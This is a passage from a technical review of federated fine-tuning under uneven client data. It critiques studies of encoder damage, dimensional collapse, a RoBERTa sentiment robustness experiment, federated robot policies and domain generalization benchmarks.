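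Luo and colleagues then froze the finished encoder and retrained the head on all the training data, which a real federation could not collect. Accuracy rose at every level of skew:

| α | FedAvg | Head retrained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 72.5% |
| 0.1 | 58.6% | 64.7% |
| 0.05 | 52.3% | 57.5% |

They conclude that the classifier is the primary reason for the loss, which is hard to accept given their own numbers. The gap between mild and severe skew was 16.3 points before retraining and 15.0 points after it, so a classifier trained on every label recovered very little of the loss from the extra skew. Most of that loss seems to come from the encoder, even though the clients' encoders resemble one another more than their classifiers do.

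Damage to the encoder shows more directly when clients' inputs differ. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, gave each client images in a different style, such as sketches or photographs, and compared the model just before and after averaging. Averaging spread out the features of images in the same class and brought those of different classes closer together. This disruption grew with depth, even though the weights in deeper layers (apart from the final classifier) changed less. Small changes in early layers apparently accumulate through the network. The features also fitted the classifier less well after averaging.

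These tests measured accuracy on each client's own kind of image. A model just trained on sketches will nearly always lose some accuracy on sketches when the server averages it with models trained on photographs, and it may gain accuracy on other kinds of image. The experiment explains how averaging disturbs a network, but a drop in accuracy on local data is poor evidence of a drop on unseen sources.

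### Dimensional collapse

An encoder may produce features with hundreds of dimensions and still use only a few of them. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Dimensional Collapse in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, found that label skew makes a shared model use fewer dimensions. They divided CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, among ten clients, both evenly and with label skew at α = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.25, where a lower α means more skew. For each trained model, they computed the covariance matrix of the test images' features and its singular values, which show how much the features vary along each independent direction. With an even split, nearly all of the 100 largest values were above a small threshold. The number above it fell steadily as α fell.

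The clients' local models showed the same collapse, so Shi and colleagues argue that the shared model inherits it from them. Their explanation uses a linear network trained by gradient flow. On one client, the training signal depends on the matrix

$$G = \sum_c \mu_c\,(e_c-\bar\gamma_c)\,\bar X_c^\top.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the share of the client's examples in class $c$, $e_c$ is the correct output for that class, $\bar\gamma_c$ is the model's average output on it, and $\bar X_c$ is the average input. Each class adds a rank-one matrix to $G$, weighted by how common the class is, so a client with only three classes has a $G$ of rank at most three. Each singular value of the encoder grows at a rate proportional to how strongly $G$ acts along its direction. Only a few of them grow much, so the features end up varying in only a few directions.

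This argument is about how directions grow, which limits what it implies for fine-tuning. A network that starts from small random weights never develops directions it doesn't need to fit its data, but a pre-trained encoder already has them. Under the same equation, a direction barely changes where $G$ is close to zero, so it would keep its pre-trained strength while a few others grew. The spectrum would become more lopsided, but the old features wouldn't disappear.

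Using few dimensions is also not always a fault. A classifier with three labels needs only two dimensions to separate them, and Zhu and colleagues treat compression within each class as a normal result of successful training. The three spectral indicators that Du and colleagues computed for RoBERTa should therefore be interpreted cautiously, since their task has three labels.

### Is the class information lost or unused?

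*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tries to separate damage in the encoder from damage in the head. It trains small image networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), with ten clients, five local passes per round and 100 rounds. The main runs prune up to 99.9% of each client's weights during local training to make the network easier to analyze, and the control runs train without pruning.

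After training, the study freezes the encoder and fits a new head in two ways. One starts from the old head and trains it for five passes on 200 images, 20 from each class. The other trains a fresh linear probe on the whole training set. These are the results for the pruned convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Clients' data | Original head | Retrained on 200 images | Probe trained on all the data |
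|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 68.3% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| α = 0.5 | 63.8% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| α = 0.2 | 55.5% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| α = 0.05 | 43.1% | 53.3% | 64.7% |

At α = 0.05, retraining the head on 200 images raises accuracy by 10.2 points but leaves it 15 points below the original IID model. The paper takes the remaining gap as a sign that the encoder has deteriorated too, but part of it comes from retraining on so few images. The IID model also loses accuracy when its head is retrained the same way, and the full probe narrows the gap between the two encoders to 3.8 points.

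The dense controls are closer to ordinary FedAvg and less favourable to the encoder. With 200 images, the dense IID model falls from 74.2% to 62.7% while the model trained at α = 0.05 rises from 49.9% to 60.7%, so the two look almost equally good. With the full probe, the IID model reaches 74.2% and the α = 0.05 model 65.8%, so about a third of the original 24.3-point gap remains after the best available repair of the head. This share is smaller than in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, but the networks and training schedules differ too much to say why.

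The evidence for the paper's most striking claim is weaker than these probe results. The paper looks for a "circuit" for each class, a small set of channels that can recognise the class with all other channels switched off. At α = 0.05 the shared model gets 0% of cat pictures right, yet its cat circuit has a "sufficiency" of 100%. Sufficiency is the circuit's accuracy on cat pictures alone, so a circuit that answered "cat" to every picture would also score 100%.

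There is good reason to suspect something of this sort. All ten circuits score at least 99.9%. If each also rejected the other nine classes, together they would classify CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, yet a probe trained on the model's features reaches only 64.7%. The companion test of "necessity" finds 0% accuracy on a class after removing its circuit, but this doesn't help with cats or deer, where accuracy was already 0% with the circuit in place. The results don't include how often the cat circuit labels a dog as a cat.

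Better support comes from a test that linearly translates the skewed model's features into the coordinates of the IID model. The IID model's head scores 12.7% on the skewed model's raw features and 66.3% on the translated ones. Because the translation is fitted to the IID model's features, it works much like a probe, and it leads to the same conclusion that much of the class information survives. All of these tests use images from the training source, so information that a new head can use on those images may still be unreliable on shifted ones.

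### Starting from a pre-trained model

Most of the experiments above start from random weights, so they probably exaggerate the problem for fine-tuning. *Where to Begin?* (2022), a study from Meta AI, compared random and pre-trained starting points on four federated benchmarks and found that pre-training reduced the effect of differences between clients' data. *Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* (2025) also reports that a pre-trained model did clearly better when ten clients had very different mixes of labels, and concludes that pre-training makes the clients' models less likely to diverge.

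The head is the exception, because in fine-tuning it usually starts from random values, and the gradients that change the encoder pass through it. A client with 890 positive reviews out of 1,000 can cut its loss quickly by raising the "positive" score of every review, either by changing the head or by shifting all the features in the direction that raises that score. A client with mostly negative reviews lowers the score in the same ways, and averaging removes some of both shifts. Whatever remains would add to the distortion that Kumar and colleagues found in pooled fine-tuning. This is an inference from the two mechanisms. An experiment could test it by checking whether, at the same α, the encoder changes less when the clients start with a head that already fits all the labels.

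## Does accuracy on shifted data fall as clients' data become more different?

Accuracy on shifted data fell in the experiment by Du and colleagues. With full fine-tuning, accuracy on three shifted datasets was 4 to 12 percentage points lower under the most uneven split of the training data than under the most even one, while accuracy on data like the clients' own rose slightly. Du and colleagues concluded that differences between clients skew the model's features. Their published scores can be explained at least as well by the models coming to answer "positive" too often. Such a bias lowers accuracy only a little on the Amazon test set, where about 84% of the reviews appear to be positive, but a lot on the three shifted datasets.

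### The four datasets

Du and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to label texts as positive, neutral or negative. They trained it on 30,000 Amazon product reviews, divided among simulated clients by label at α = 10, 1 and 0.1, and combined the clients' models with FedAvg. They took most other settings, including the learning rates and the number of rounds, from the FedPETuning benchmark. In a side experiment, they varied the total number of clients while keeping ten reporting in each round, and found no significant effect on accuracy.

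The datasets come from the BOSS benchmark, introduced in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built it because they found existing tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness too easy. For each task, they chose a large, varied training dataset, then looked for test sets that came from other kinds of source, differed in content, and caused a model trained on the first dataset to lose a lot of accuracy. They compared content using SimCSE, a model that represents similar texts with similar vectors.

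| Test set | Texts | Test examples | SimCSE similarity to Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 38,905 | 100 |
| DynaSent | Sentences meant to be hard for sentiment models | 4,320 | 57.3 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 20,622 | 24.7 |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 1,067 | 33.7 |

Similarity to Amazon is a poor guide to difficulty here. DynaSent is the closest of the three to Amazon but also the hardest, because it was designed to be. *DynaSent* (2020) explains that the first part of the test set was built so that an earlier sentiment model would do no better than chance on it. Yuan and colleagues kept only Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars and filtered SST's sentiment scores in the same way. This made SST easier by removing its mildly positive and mildly negative sentences.

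### Accuracy under even and uneven splits

These are the results for full fine-tuning:

| Test set | α = 10 | α = 0.1 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (in-distribution) | 89.6% | 90.8% | +1.2 |
| DynaSent | 41.8% | 37.9% | −3.9 |
| SemEval | 50.9% | 40.4% | −10.5 |
| SST | 72.3% | 60.0% | −12.3 |

The choice of test examples cannot explain losses this large. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points on SST, the smallest test set, and about 1 point on DynaSent. DynaSent's loss looks small partly because the model started only 8.5 points above the 33.3% expected from random guessing among three classes, and it lost nearly half of that margin.

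Slow or incomplete training would not produce this pattern either. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned models on pooled Amazon reviews, varying the model size, training time and amount of data. Models that did better on Amazon also did better on the other three sets, and each extra point on Amazon came with a larger gain on those sets once Amazon accuracy passed roughly 85%. A model that gains a point on Amazon should therefore also gain on the other sets, but here it lost up to 12 points on them.

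It is less clear whether accuracy falls steadily as clients' data become more different. Du and colleagues describe a decline across the whole range of α, but BitFit's accuracy on SST fell from 73.0% at α = 10 to 60.4% at α = 1 and then barely changed, ending at 60.2%. On DynaSent and SemEval, it recovered slightly between α = 1 and α = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues found that clients' label mixes in the FedPETuning splits were about equally far apart at α = 10 and α = 1. If the same was true here, most of BitFit's drop in accuracy came where the differences between clients changed least.

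### Three indicators of robustness

Du and colleagues looked for the cause in the model itself. They computed three indicators during training, two of them from the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of a matrix. Write $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ for each value's share of the total. Singular value entropy (SVE) measures how evenly the matrix spreads its strength over its directions, and the largest singular value ratio (LSVR) is the share of the strongest direction:

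$$\text{SVE} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{LSVR} = p_1.$$

A matrix with singular values 4, 3 and 3 has an LSVR of 0.4 and an SVE of 1.09 (using natural logarithms). With values 8, 1 and 1, the LSVR rises to 0.8 and the SVE falls to 0.64. Du and colleagues treat a high SVE as a sign of diverse features and a low LSVR as a sign that the features will transfer to other data.

The third indicator, the gradient deviation angle (GDA), compares fine-tuned weights $\theta_{ft}$ with pre-trained weights $\theta_{pre}$. It projects the first onto the second and asks how much is left over:

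$$\text{GDA} = \frac{\|\theta_{ft} - P_{\theta_{pre}}(\theta_{ft})\|}{\|\theta_{ft}\|}.$$

The preprint's formula divides one set of weights by another, so using their norms is an interpretation. If the pre-trained weights are (1, 0) and the fine-tuned weights are (4, 3), the projection is (4, 0), the remainder is (0, 3), and the GDA is 3/5 = 0.6. This is the sine of the angle between the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights, which is about 37 degrees. The GDA does not involve gradients, despite its name. It also ignores size, so it would be zero if fine-tuning doubled every weight.

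All three measures moved in the direction that Du and colleagues associate with poor robustness. In the LoRA runs, which they present in detail, SVE fell quickly as the clients' data became more different, LSVR rose from about 0.06 at α = 10 to around 0.5 at α = 0.1, and GDA rose unevenly. They report the same trends for the other fine-tuning methods and conclude that uneven data make the model capture fewer features and move further from its robust pre-trained state.

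### The indicators describe a new head

In the main text of the preprint, Du and colleagues describe the indicators as properties of the model's feature space. But they explain in the appendix that, partly to save computation, they computed the indicators from the weights of the classifier, which was a new head.

The parameter counts confirm this. RoBERTa's usual classification head has a hidden layer of 768 × 768 weights and an output layer of 768 × 3, which makes 592,899 parameters including biases. Rank-8 LoRA corrections to two 768 × 768 matrices in each of the encoder's 12 layers add 294,912, for a total of 887,811, exactly the number of trainable parameters that Du and colleagues report for LoRA. The software interface they used starts both layers of this head from random values, so a change in these weights can't show that federated training damaged anything the model had learned in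 pre-training.

The GDA also lacks a pre-trained head to compare with, so the appendix uses the classifier's own weights from the previous round in place of $\theta_{pre}$. The indicator then measures how sharply the head changes direction from one round to the next. A high value may mean only that successive groups of clients pull the head in different directions, which is to be expected with uneven labels even if the encoder never changed.

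The reported LSVR of 0.06 cannot come from a three-class output layer, which has only three singular values and therefore an LSVR of at least 1/3. It most likely comes from the hidden layer. A random 768 × 768 matrix has an LSVR of about 0.003. At 0.5, one direction would be as strong as the other 767 combined, and for most texts the layer's output would vary almost entirely along that direction. A head like this has trouble telling three classes apart. Consistent with this, the LoRA model at α = 0.1 got 33.5% on DynaSent, compared with 33.3% for giving every sentence the same label.

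The encoder may still be damaged, but these indicators are not evidence that it is, and the head is worth examining more closely.

### Two methods with the same four scores

At α = 0.1, prefix tuning and adapter tuning have identical accuracy on all four test sets: 84.4% on Amazon, 33.3% on DynaSent, 34.2% on SemEval and 37.4% on SST. The two methods change the model in quite different ways, and the test sets contain 64,914 examples, so two working classifiers would be very unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point on every set. The matching scores suggest that both models give every text the same label.

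The class shares of the test sets make it possible to check this.

| Test set | Known class shares | Prefix tuning and adapters, α = 0.1 | T5-3B without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Unpublished | 84.4% | 84.55% |
| DynaSent | 33.3% each | 33.3% | 33.63% |
| SemEval | 34.2% positive, 50.1% neutral, 15.7% negative | 34.2% | 34.27% |
| SST | 36.5% neutral | 37.4% | 37.68% |

*Emotions are Subtle* (2021) lists 1,200 DynaSent test sentences per class in the first round of data collection and 240 per class in the second. BOSS merges the two rounds, so a model that gives every sentence the same label scores exactly a third. For SemEval, *Lexicon Integrated CNN Models with Attention for Sentiment Analysis* (2016) lists 7,059 positive, 10,342 neutral and 3,231 negative test tweets, so the score of 34.2% matches labeling every tweet "positive" but not labeling every tweet "neutral" or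 "negative".

The match on SemEval holds only if BOSS kept the natural mix of labels in that test set. Yuan and colleagues describe balancing SemEval by discarding surplus examples, but a balanced test set could hold at most 3 × 3,231 = 9,693 tweets, and the BOSS test set has more than 20,000. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019) also reports that the tweets collected for the task were mostly neutral, which fits the mix in the test set.

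On SST, a score of 37.4% means 399 correct answers out of 1,067. The test set has 389 neutral sentences, according to *Emotions are Subtle*, so a model that always answered "neutral" would have scored 36.5%. If the models always answered "positive" here too, the set must contain 399 positive sentences and 279 negative ones.

Only Amazon's class shares have to be inferred. Yuan and colleagues balanced the training data, with 10,000 reviews per class, but do not say whether they balanced the test data. If they did, giving the same answer every time would score 33.3% on Amazon as well. An unbalanced test set with 84.4% positive reviews would fit the rest of the evidence, and Amazon reviews tend to be positive. In a sample of 983 reviews, *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) found far more positive reviews than neutral or negative ones.

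The last column of the table offers better support. It shows how T5-3B, a general language model, scored when Yuan and colleagues tested it on the same four sets without fine-tuning it. Its scores are within 0.3 points of the suspected single-class scores on every set, and adding example reviews to its prompt changed none of them. T5-3B apparently also answered "positive" to almost everything, though it was tested in a different laboratory and had no federated training.

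Someone may also have pasted one column of results into the table twice. Even then, the numbers would be those of a constant classifier, so at least one of the two methods produced a model that gives every input the same label. That model's 84.4% on Amazon would not be evidence that it still worked on in-distribution data.

### How a bias could raise one score and lower the others

Full fine-tuning did not collapse in this way. At α = 0.1 it still scored 22.6 points more on SST than a constant "positive" would, 6.2 points more on SemEval and 4.6 points more on DynaSent. A partial bias could nevertheless produce the pattern in its results. These invented numbers show how, for one model that treats the classes evenly and another that favours "positive":

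| Model | Positive texts labelled correctly | Other texts labelled correctly | Accuracy if 84.4% are positive | Accuracy if a third are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 90% | 87% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| Biased | 96% | 60% | 90.4% | 72.0% |

The biased model gains about one point on the first test set and loses 16 on the second. The texts within each class are the same in both sets, so the whole difference comes from how common each class is.

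Some bias towards "positive" is correct for Amazon's test set, because the training data gave all three classes equal weight. Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives a review a 10% chance of being positive and a 90% chance of being negative. If 84.4% of the test reviews are positive and 7.8% are negative, multiplying each chance by its class's share gives 0.844 × 0.10 = 0.084 for "positive" and 0.078 × 0.90 = 0.070 for "negative", so "positive" becomes the better answer. On DynaSent, where the classes are equally common, the better answer is still "negative".

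So a growing bias should first raise Amazon accuracy, as the model assigns more borderline reviews to the class they most often belong to, and then lower it towards 84.4%, as the model assigns clearly negative reviews to that class too. All four parameter-efficient methods showed this pattern. Their Amazon accuracy rose by 1.8 to 4.4 points from α = 10 to α = 1, then fell at α = 0.1, reaching 84.4% in two cases. Feature distortion could also lower OOD accuracy while leaving Amazon accuracy intact, but it doesn't explain this rise and fall or why accuracy would end at the share of one class.

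With full fine-tuning, the fall on SST from 72.3% to 60.0% amounts to only about 131 sentences. If the 37.4% score matches the share of positive sentences, the set has 668 neutral and negative ones, and changing about a fifth of those from a correct label to "positive" would account for the fall.

The reverse of this effect may appear in BOSS. Yuan and colleagues tried an ensemble method meant to stop a model from relying on shortcuts in its training data. It cut a T5 model's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.9% to 50.7%, but raised its accuracy on SemEval tweets from 49.9% to 55.0%. A model that had started predicting "neutral" more often would show this pattern, since half of the SemEval tweets are neutral and few Amazon reviews can be. Yuan and colleagues published only accuracies, so this explanation is also a guess.

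The bias and the skewed features may also be the same change. If clients with mostly positive reviews shift every text's features towards "positive", this changes the encoder but may preserve the distinctions between texts. Such a shift would be much easier to correct than a real loss of features, because adding a constant to each of the three class scores could undo most of it.

### Why the bias would be towards "positive"

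The weak point of this explanation is that no class is the most common in the pooled training data. Uneven splits bias individual clients, but toward all three classes, so averaging should remove most of the bias.

Averaging across clients will not remove all of the label skew when only some of the clients report. Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data report in each round, and each draws its label mix from a Dirichlet distribution. The share of positive reviews in a round averages 33%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points at α = 10, 7.5 points at α = 1 and 13 points at α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, about one round in six would have more than 46% positive reviews, and other rounds would have equally large surpluses of neutral or negative reviews. The final model would favour whichever labels were common in the last few rounds. These swings would also explain why the head turned more sharply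 from round to round as α fell.

On this account, the direction of the bias is due to chance. All the methods could share it if they used the same split and the same sequence of clients. A different split or sequence might have produced a bias towards "neutral", and then Amazon accuracy would have dropped sharply while SemEval accuracy might have held up. The result looks like a specific loss of robustness because in-distribution accuracy appears stable, but that stability would also be due to chance.

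The choice of evaluation round could also favour "positive". Du and colleagues tested on one part of the Amazon data and set aside another for validation. If the validation part had the same surplus of positive reviews, picking the round with the best validation accuracy would tend to pick a model that leaned towards "positive". They do not state how they chose the round or give the label mix of the validation data.

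### What the experiment leaves out

The most serious gap is the lack of repeated runs, because chance may affect the results so much. Du and colleagues report one accuracy for each method, value of α and test set, with no spread over random seeds or draws of the client split. They also report t-tests on groups of accuracies but don't explain whether each accuracy comes from a separate run. Successive rounds of one run would not be independent repeats. Five draws of the client split at α = 0.1, with accuracy reported for each class, would show whether the bias exists and whether it is always in the same direction.

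The encoder needs to be tested separately from the head. Since the Amazon reviews are public, researchers could freeze RoBERTa's encoder, retrain the head on all the training data, as Luo and colleagues did with images, and test the result on DynaSent, SemEval and SST. If the encoder trained at α = 0.1 then did as well as the one trained at α = 10, the head caused the lower accuracy. If it still did worse, that would be evidence of skewed features, which Du and colleagues' indicators do not provide.

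The experiment also covers only one task and one model, which has about 125 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues got 74.5% on DynaSent from the much larger gpt-3.5-turbo without fine-tuning, compared with the 41.8% that RoBERTa reached after fine-tuning at α = 10. It is an open question how much of that higher accuracy a larger model would lose with uneven clients. The clients also differed only in their labels. BOSS's Amazon data come from 29 product categories, so giving each client different categories would have tested differences in input too, with no new data. A year later, *FedEAT* (2025), a paper on making federated language models more robust, still described domain adaptation as not thoroughly explored for such models.

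Finally, the comparison between α = 10 and α = 0.1 does not include a model trained on pooled data. The closest available is the T5 model that Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on pooled Amazon reviews. It scored 90.9% on Amazon, 47.4% on DynaSent, 49.9% on SemEval and 75.2% on SST, close to the federated RoBERTa at α = 10 on every set except DynaSent. Because the two models differ and were trained with different settings, these scores cannot establish that federation does little harm when clients are alike, though they are consistent with it.

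## Is a federated model less robust than one fine-tuned on pooled data?

Federation does not consistently make a model less robust. In the few experiments that test federated and pooled models on the same shifted data, the federated models sometimes do much worse, sometimes about as well, and occasionally better. Only this comparison can separate the effect of federation from the loss of robustness that fine-tuning causes on its own, and Du and colleagues could not make it because they had no pooled model.

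In a fair comparison, both models have the same data, starting weights, amount of training and rule for choosing the final version. The most detailed study of fine-tuned models meets only some of these conditions.

### Three robot policies

In September 2026, Duan and colleagues compared federated and pooled fine-tuning of three vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The models were π0.5 (3.2 billion parameters), GR00T N1.7 (3.1 billion) and SmolVLA (0.45 billion). The training data were 1,693 demonstrations of 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Each of eight clients held the demonstrations for five tasks that no other client had. In every round, each client trained for 250 steps, and the server combined the results with FedAvg. The clients trained all the weights of π0.5 and SmolVLA, but only GR00T's action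 head, the part that produces movements.

They then tested the policies on LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the LIBERO benchmark that rewords the instruction, changes how the objects look, moves them, or changes the goal. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's test scenes are nearly identical to its training scenes, so a policy can score above 90% by repeating memorized movements. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column averages the four shifts, excluding the unshifted test.

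| Policy | Fine-tuning | No shift | Swapped positions | Changed appearance | Reworded instruction | Changed goal | Average of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Pooled | 97.00 | 22.50 | 87.50 | 97.50 | 4.50 | 53.00 |
| π0.5 | Federated | 97.50 | 43.25 | 83.50 | 97.00 | 4.75 | 57.13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Pooled | 96.75 | 2.00 | 79.00 | 93.25 | 5.00 | 44.81 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Federated | 91.00 | 8.75 | 73.75 | 92.25 | 4.00 | 44.69 |
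| SmolVLA | Pooled | 90.00 | 0.00 | 62.75 | 89.50 | 3.25 | 38.88 |
| SmolVLA | Federated | 75.25 | 0.50 | 56.50 | 77.00 | 4.00 | 34.50 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that federated fine-tuning is as robust as pooled fine-tuning, but their conclusion depends almost entirely on the results for swapped positions. Without those results, the federated π0.5 goes from 4.1 points ahead of the pooled version to 1.4 points behind, GR00T goes from nearly tied to 2.4 points behind, and SmolVLA goes from 4.4 points behind to 6.0 points behind.

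They also point out that the federated policies' deficits shrink under shift. This is partly because some shifts bring both policies' scores close to zero, which leaves little room for a gap and lowers the average. Every policy fails at least 95% of the time when the goal changes, and both versions of SmolVLA almost always fail when objects swap places. On reworded instructions, where SmolVLA still works, the federated version trails by 12.5 points, not much less than its 14.75-point deficit without shift.

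High scores on reworded instructions are weak evidence of robustness, because a policy that ignores the instruction will pass that test and still fail when the goal changes. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters, the robot made nearly the same movements.

The federated version scored lower than the pooled one on changed appearance for all three policies, by 4.0, 5.25 and 6.25 points. With 400 trials per score, each gap is within two standard errors, though chance is less likely to have produced all three. The federated versions of GR00T and SmolVLA scored lower mostly because they were already worse without the shift. Changing the objects lowered both versions of GR00T by about 17 or 18 points, and the federated SmolVLA fell less than the pooled one (19 points against 27). π0.5 was the only policy whose federated version fell more than its pooled version (14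 points against 9.5).

### Did averaging erase memorized positions?

With swapped positions, the federated π0.5 succeeded in 173 of 400 trials and the pooled one in 90. For GR00T, the counts were 35 and 8. These differences are large enough to need an explanation, but trials of the same task are not independent, and GR00T's 27 extra successes could have come from as few as three tasks.

Duan and colleagues suggest that averaging removes memorized layouts. Each client trains only on the layouts of its own five tasks, so the average should keep what the eight models have in common and cancel what each has memorized. A pooled model trains on all 40 layouts and can memorize them. There is good evidence that policies memorize layouts. Zhou and colleagues found that policies reach for where an object stood in training, and even close the gripper on empty air after someone has removed the object.

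There is also evidence that averaging weights can help a robot with new positions. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned policies without federation on 50 to 100 demonstrations of a task, then interpolated between the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights. On real robots, the resulting policies' success rate in new scenes was about 40% higher on average than with the best earlier fine-tuning methods. But the pre-trained weights in this mix were never fitted to the new task's layouts, whereas FedAvg averages eight fine-tuned models and then sends the average back for more training.

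Repeated training rounds weaken the explanation, because averaging delays this kind of memorization but doesn't prevent it. Suppose one weight stores a layout that only one of eight equally large clients has, and the other seven clients don't change that weight. If the client moves the weight all the way to the value that best fits its data in every round, averaging moves the shared weight one eighth of the remaining distance each time. After 10 rounds 26% of the distance remains, after 20 rounds 7%, and after 50 rounds about 0.1%.

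A client's layout stays suppressed only if other clients' training keeps pushing the weight back. That would also suppress any skill that only one client's data can teach, yet the federated π0.5 learned the 40 tasks as well as the pooled one. The explanation therefore holds only if clients share most of their skills, such as grasping and placing, but not their layouts. This is plausible for LIBERO, but Duan and colleagues did not test the explanation directly and offer it only as a possibility.

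### The pooled policies had different training

The pooled π0.5 may simply have memorized more because of how its developers trained it. Duan and colleagues took a publicly released checkpoint, already fine-tuned on LIBERO, and scored it with their own software. Their average of 22.5% over LIBERO's four groups of tasks is believable. Zhou and colleagues got 38% for the official π0.5 checkpoint on one of those groups with changed positions, and the two results would fit if the other three groups averaged about 17%. This makes a scoring error less likely, but it doesn't show whether the pooled and federated policies had comparable training.

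Differences in training length could matter a lot. When Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on single LIBERO tasks, longer training made it steadily worse at other tasks and eventually worse even in familiar scenes. Every version they tested also had a large gap between familiar and shifted scenes. A pooled policy trained for a different number of steps or at a different learning rate might therefore have done better or worse on swapped positions, even without federation.

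For GR00T, the pooled version came from the model's official fine-tuning script. Only SmolVLA's pooled version came from the same software as the federated one, run with a single client. The SmolVLA versions are therefore the best-matched pair of the three, but they can't be used to test for memorized positions because both failed almost every time.

The choice of checkpoint also favoured the federated models. Duan and colleagues report each federated run's best score over the rounds they evaluated, whereas the pooled π0.5 was a single finished checkpoint. At a success rate of 97%, a score from 400 trials has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so picking the best of five equally good checkpoints would add about one point on average. That is more than the federated π0.5's half-point lead on the unshifted test. The scores on shifted scenes are less affected because the checkpoint was chosen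 by its unshifted score, but the federated run still benefited from being able to stop at a favourable round.

A better test would train π0.5 on the pooled data with the same software and total number of steps, and compare it with the federated version at several points in training. It should also include a second federated model whose clients each hold a few demonstrations of every task. If federation helps because clients have different layouts to memorize, this second model should lose the advantage on swapped positions. If it keeps the advantage, the cause is more likely averaging in general or another part of the training schedule.

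### Real robots at different sites

Pooled fine-tuning was clearly better on physical robots. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to control cheap, open-source SO-101 arms, using 50 demonstrations for each of six cube-stacking tasks. With two sites, the pooled policy succeeded in 70.8% of 120 trials and the federated one in 55.0%. In a separate experiment with three sites, the figures were 67.8% and 43.3% of 180 trials.

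These trials test policies on partly unfamiliar data. Every site's arm had to do all six tasks, but each site had collected demonstrations for only some of them. The arm therefore had to do a task demonstrated only at another site in half of the two-site trials and two thirds of the three-site trials. All the sites and tasks were in the training data, so the results show how well a policy combines what it learned from different clients. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform at a site outside the federation.

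The gap probably arises because the physical arms were calibrated differently and their operators had different habits. LIBERO's clients differ in their tasks but share one simulated robot. For one wrist joint, the commands recorded at two physical sites were about 102 degrees apart and did not overlap. The federated policy usually reached the right cube but failed to hold it firmly or place it precisely, as one would expect if the average of two sites' commands suits neither arm.

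Pooled training faces the same conflict. But the camera images show which site the robot is at, so a model trained on all the sites together can learn different commands for each. A client that trains on only one site never has to learn that distinction. This would explain why pooled training worked better, though Duan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also tested the policies from the three-site experiment in a simulation of one site, using 258 cube layouts taken from the demonstrations. With the cubes in their original places, the pooled policy completed the stack in 13.6% of attempts and the federated one in 7.8%. They then moved the cubes by up to 1, 3 and 5 cm. Both policies performed worse, and the pooled one still outperformed the federated one at every distance.

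This counts against the idea that averaging generally makes a policy less dependent on exact positions. The test is not decisive, because there were three clients instead of eight, the cubes moved only a few centimetres, and the federated policy was already worse at grasping. A better measure would be the share of its original success that each policy keeps as the cubes move, though this would be imprecise here because the policies started with only about 35 and 20 successful stacks. The very low scores also suggest that the simulated images were themselves a large shift from the real ones.

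### Images, text and code from new sources

*Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization* (2023) compares federated and pooled training on images and text under more closely matched conditions. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye fixed the total computation for each dataset, chose the final model by its score on validation sources kept out of training, and repeated each experiment three times. The federated runs had 100 clients and used a variant of FedAvg with the Adam optimizer.

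They also varied how the sources, such as hospitals or camera locations, were spread across the clients. At one extreme, all clients had the same mix of sources. At the other, each client had data from a single source, or from several sources that no other client had. The table gives test scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Test data | Pooled | Clients with the same mix | Clients with separate sources |
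|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Pictures in a new style | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| IWildCam | Animal photographs from new camera locations | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Py150 | Program code from new projects | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CelebA | Subgroups of face images | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| CivilComments | Subgroups of online comments | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

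The middle column separates the effect of federation itself from the effect of differences between clients. On IWildCam, federation with similar clients lowered performance by 4 points, and differences between clients lowered it by another 10. On Py150, the whole 4-point loss came from differences between clients. On CivilComments, federation with similar clients lowered performance by 18 points, and differences between clients by only 3 more. On PACS and Camelyon17, neither lowered performance.

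CelebA and CivilComments test a milder kind of shift, because the subgroups in the test data also occur in the training data and only their proportions change. The large loss on CelebA also depends on the training method. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, which can leave a model inaccurate on a small subgroup. With methods that minimize the worst-case error instead, the gap on CelebA shrinks from 32 points to 4. GroupDRO, which trains on pooled data, scored 0.87, and AFL, a federated method, scored 0.83 with separate sources.

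Some of the losses are probably not specific to shifted data. When Bai and colleagues compared federated and pooled models on new examples from familiar sources, federated training again had particular trouble with IWildCam and CivilComments. A model that has not learned the task well will also do badly on new sources. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy held up on familiar data but fell on shifted data.

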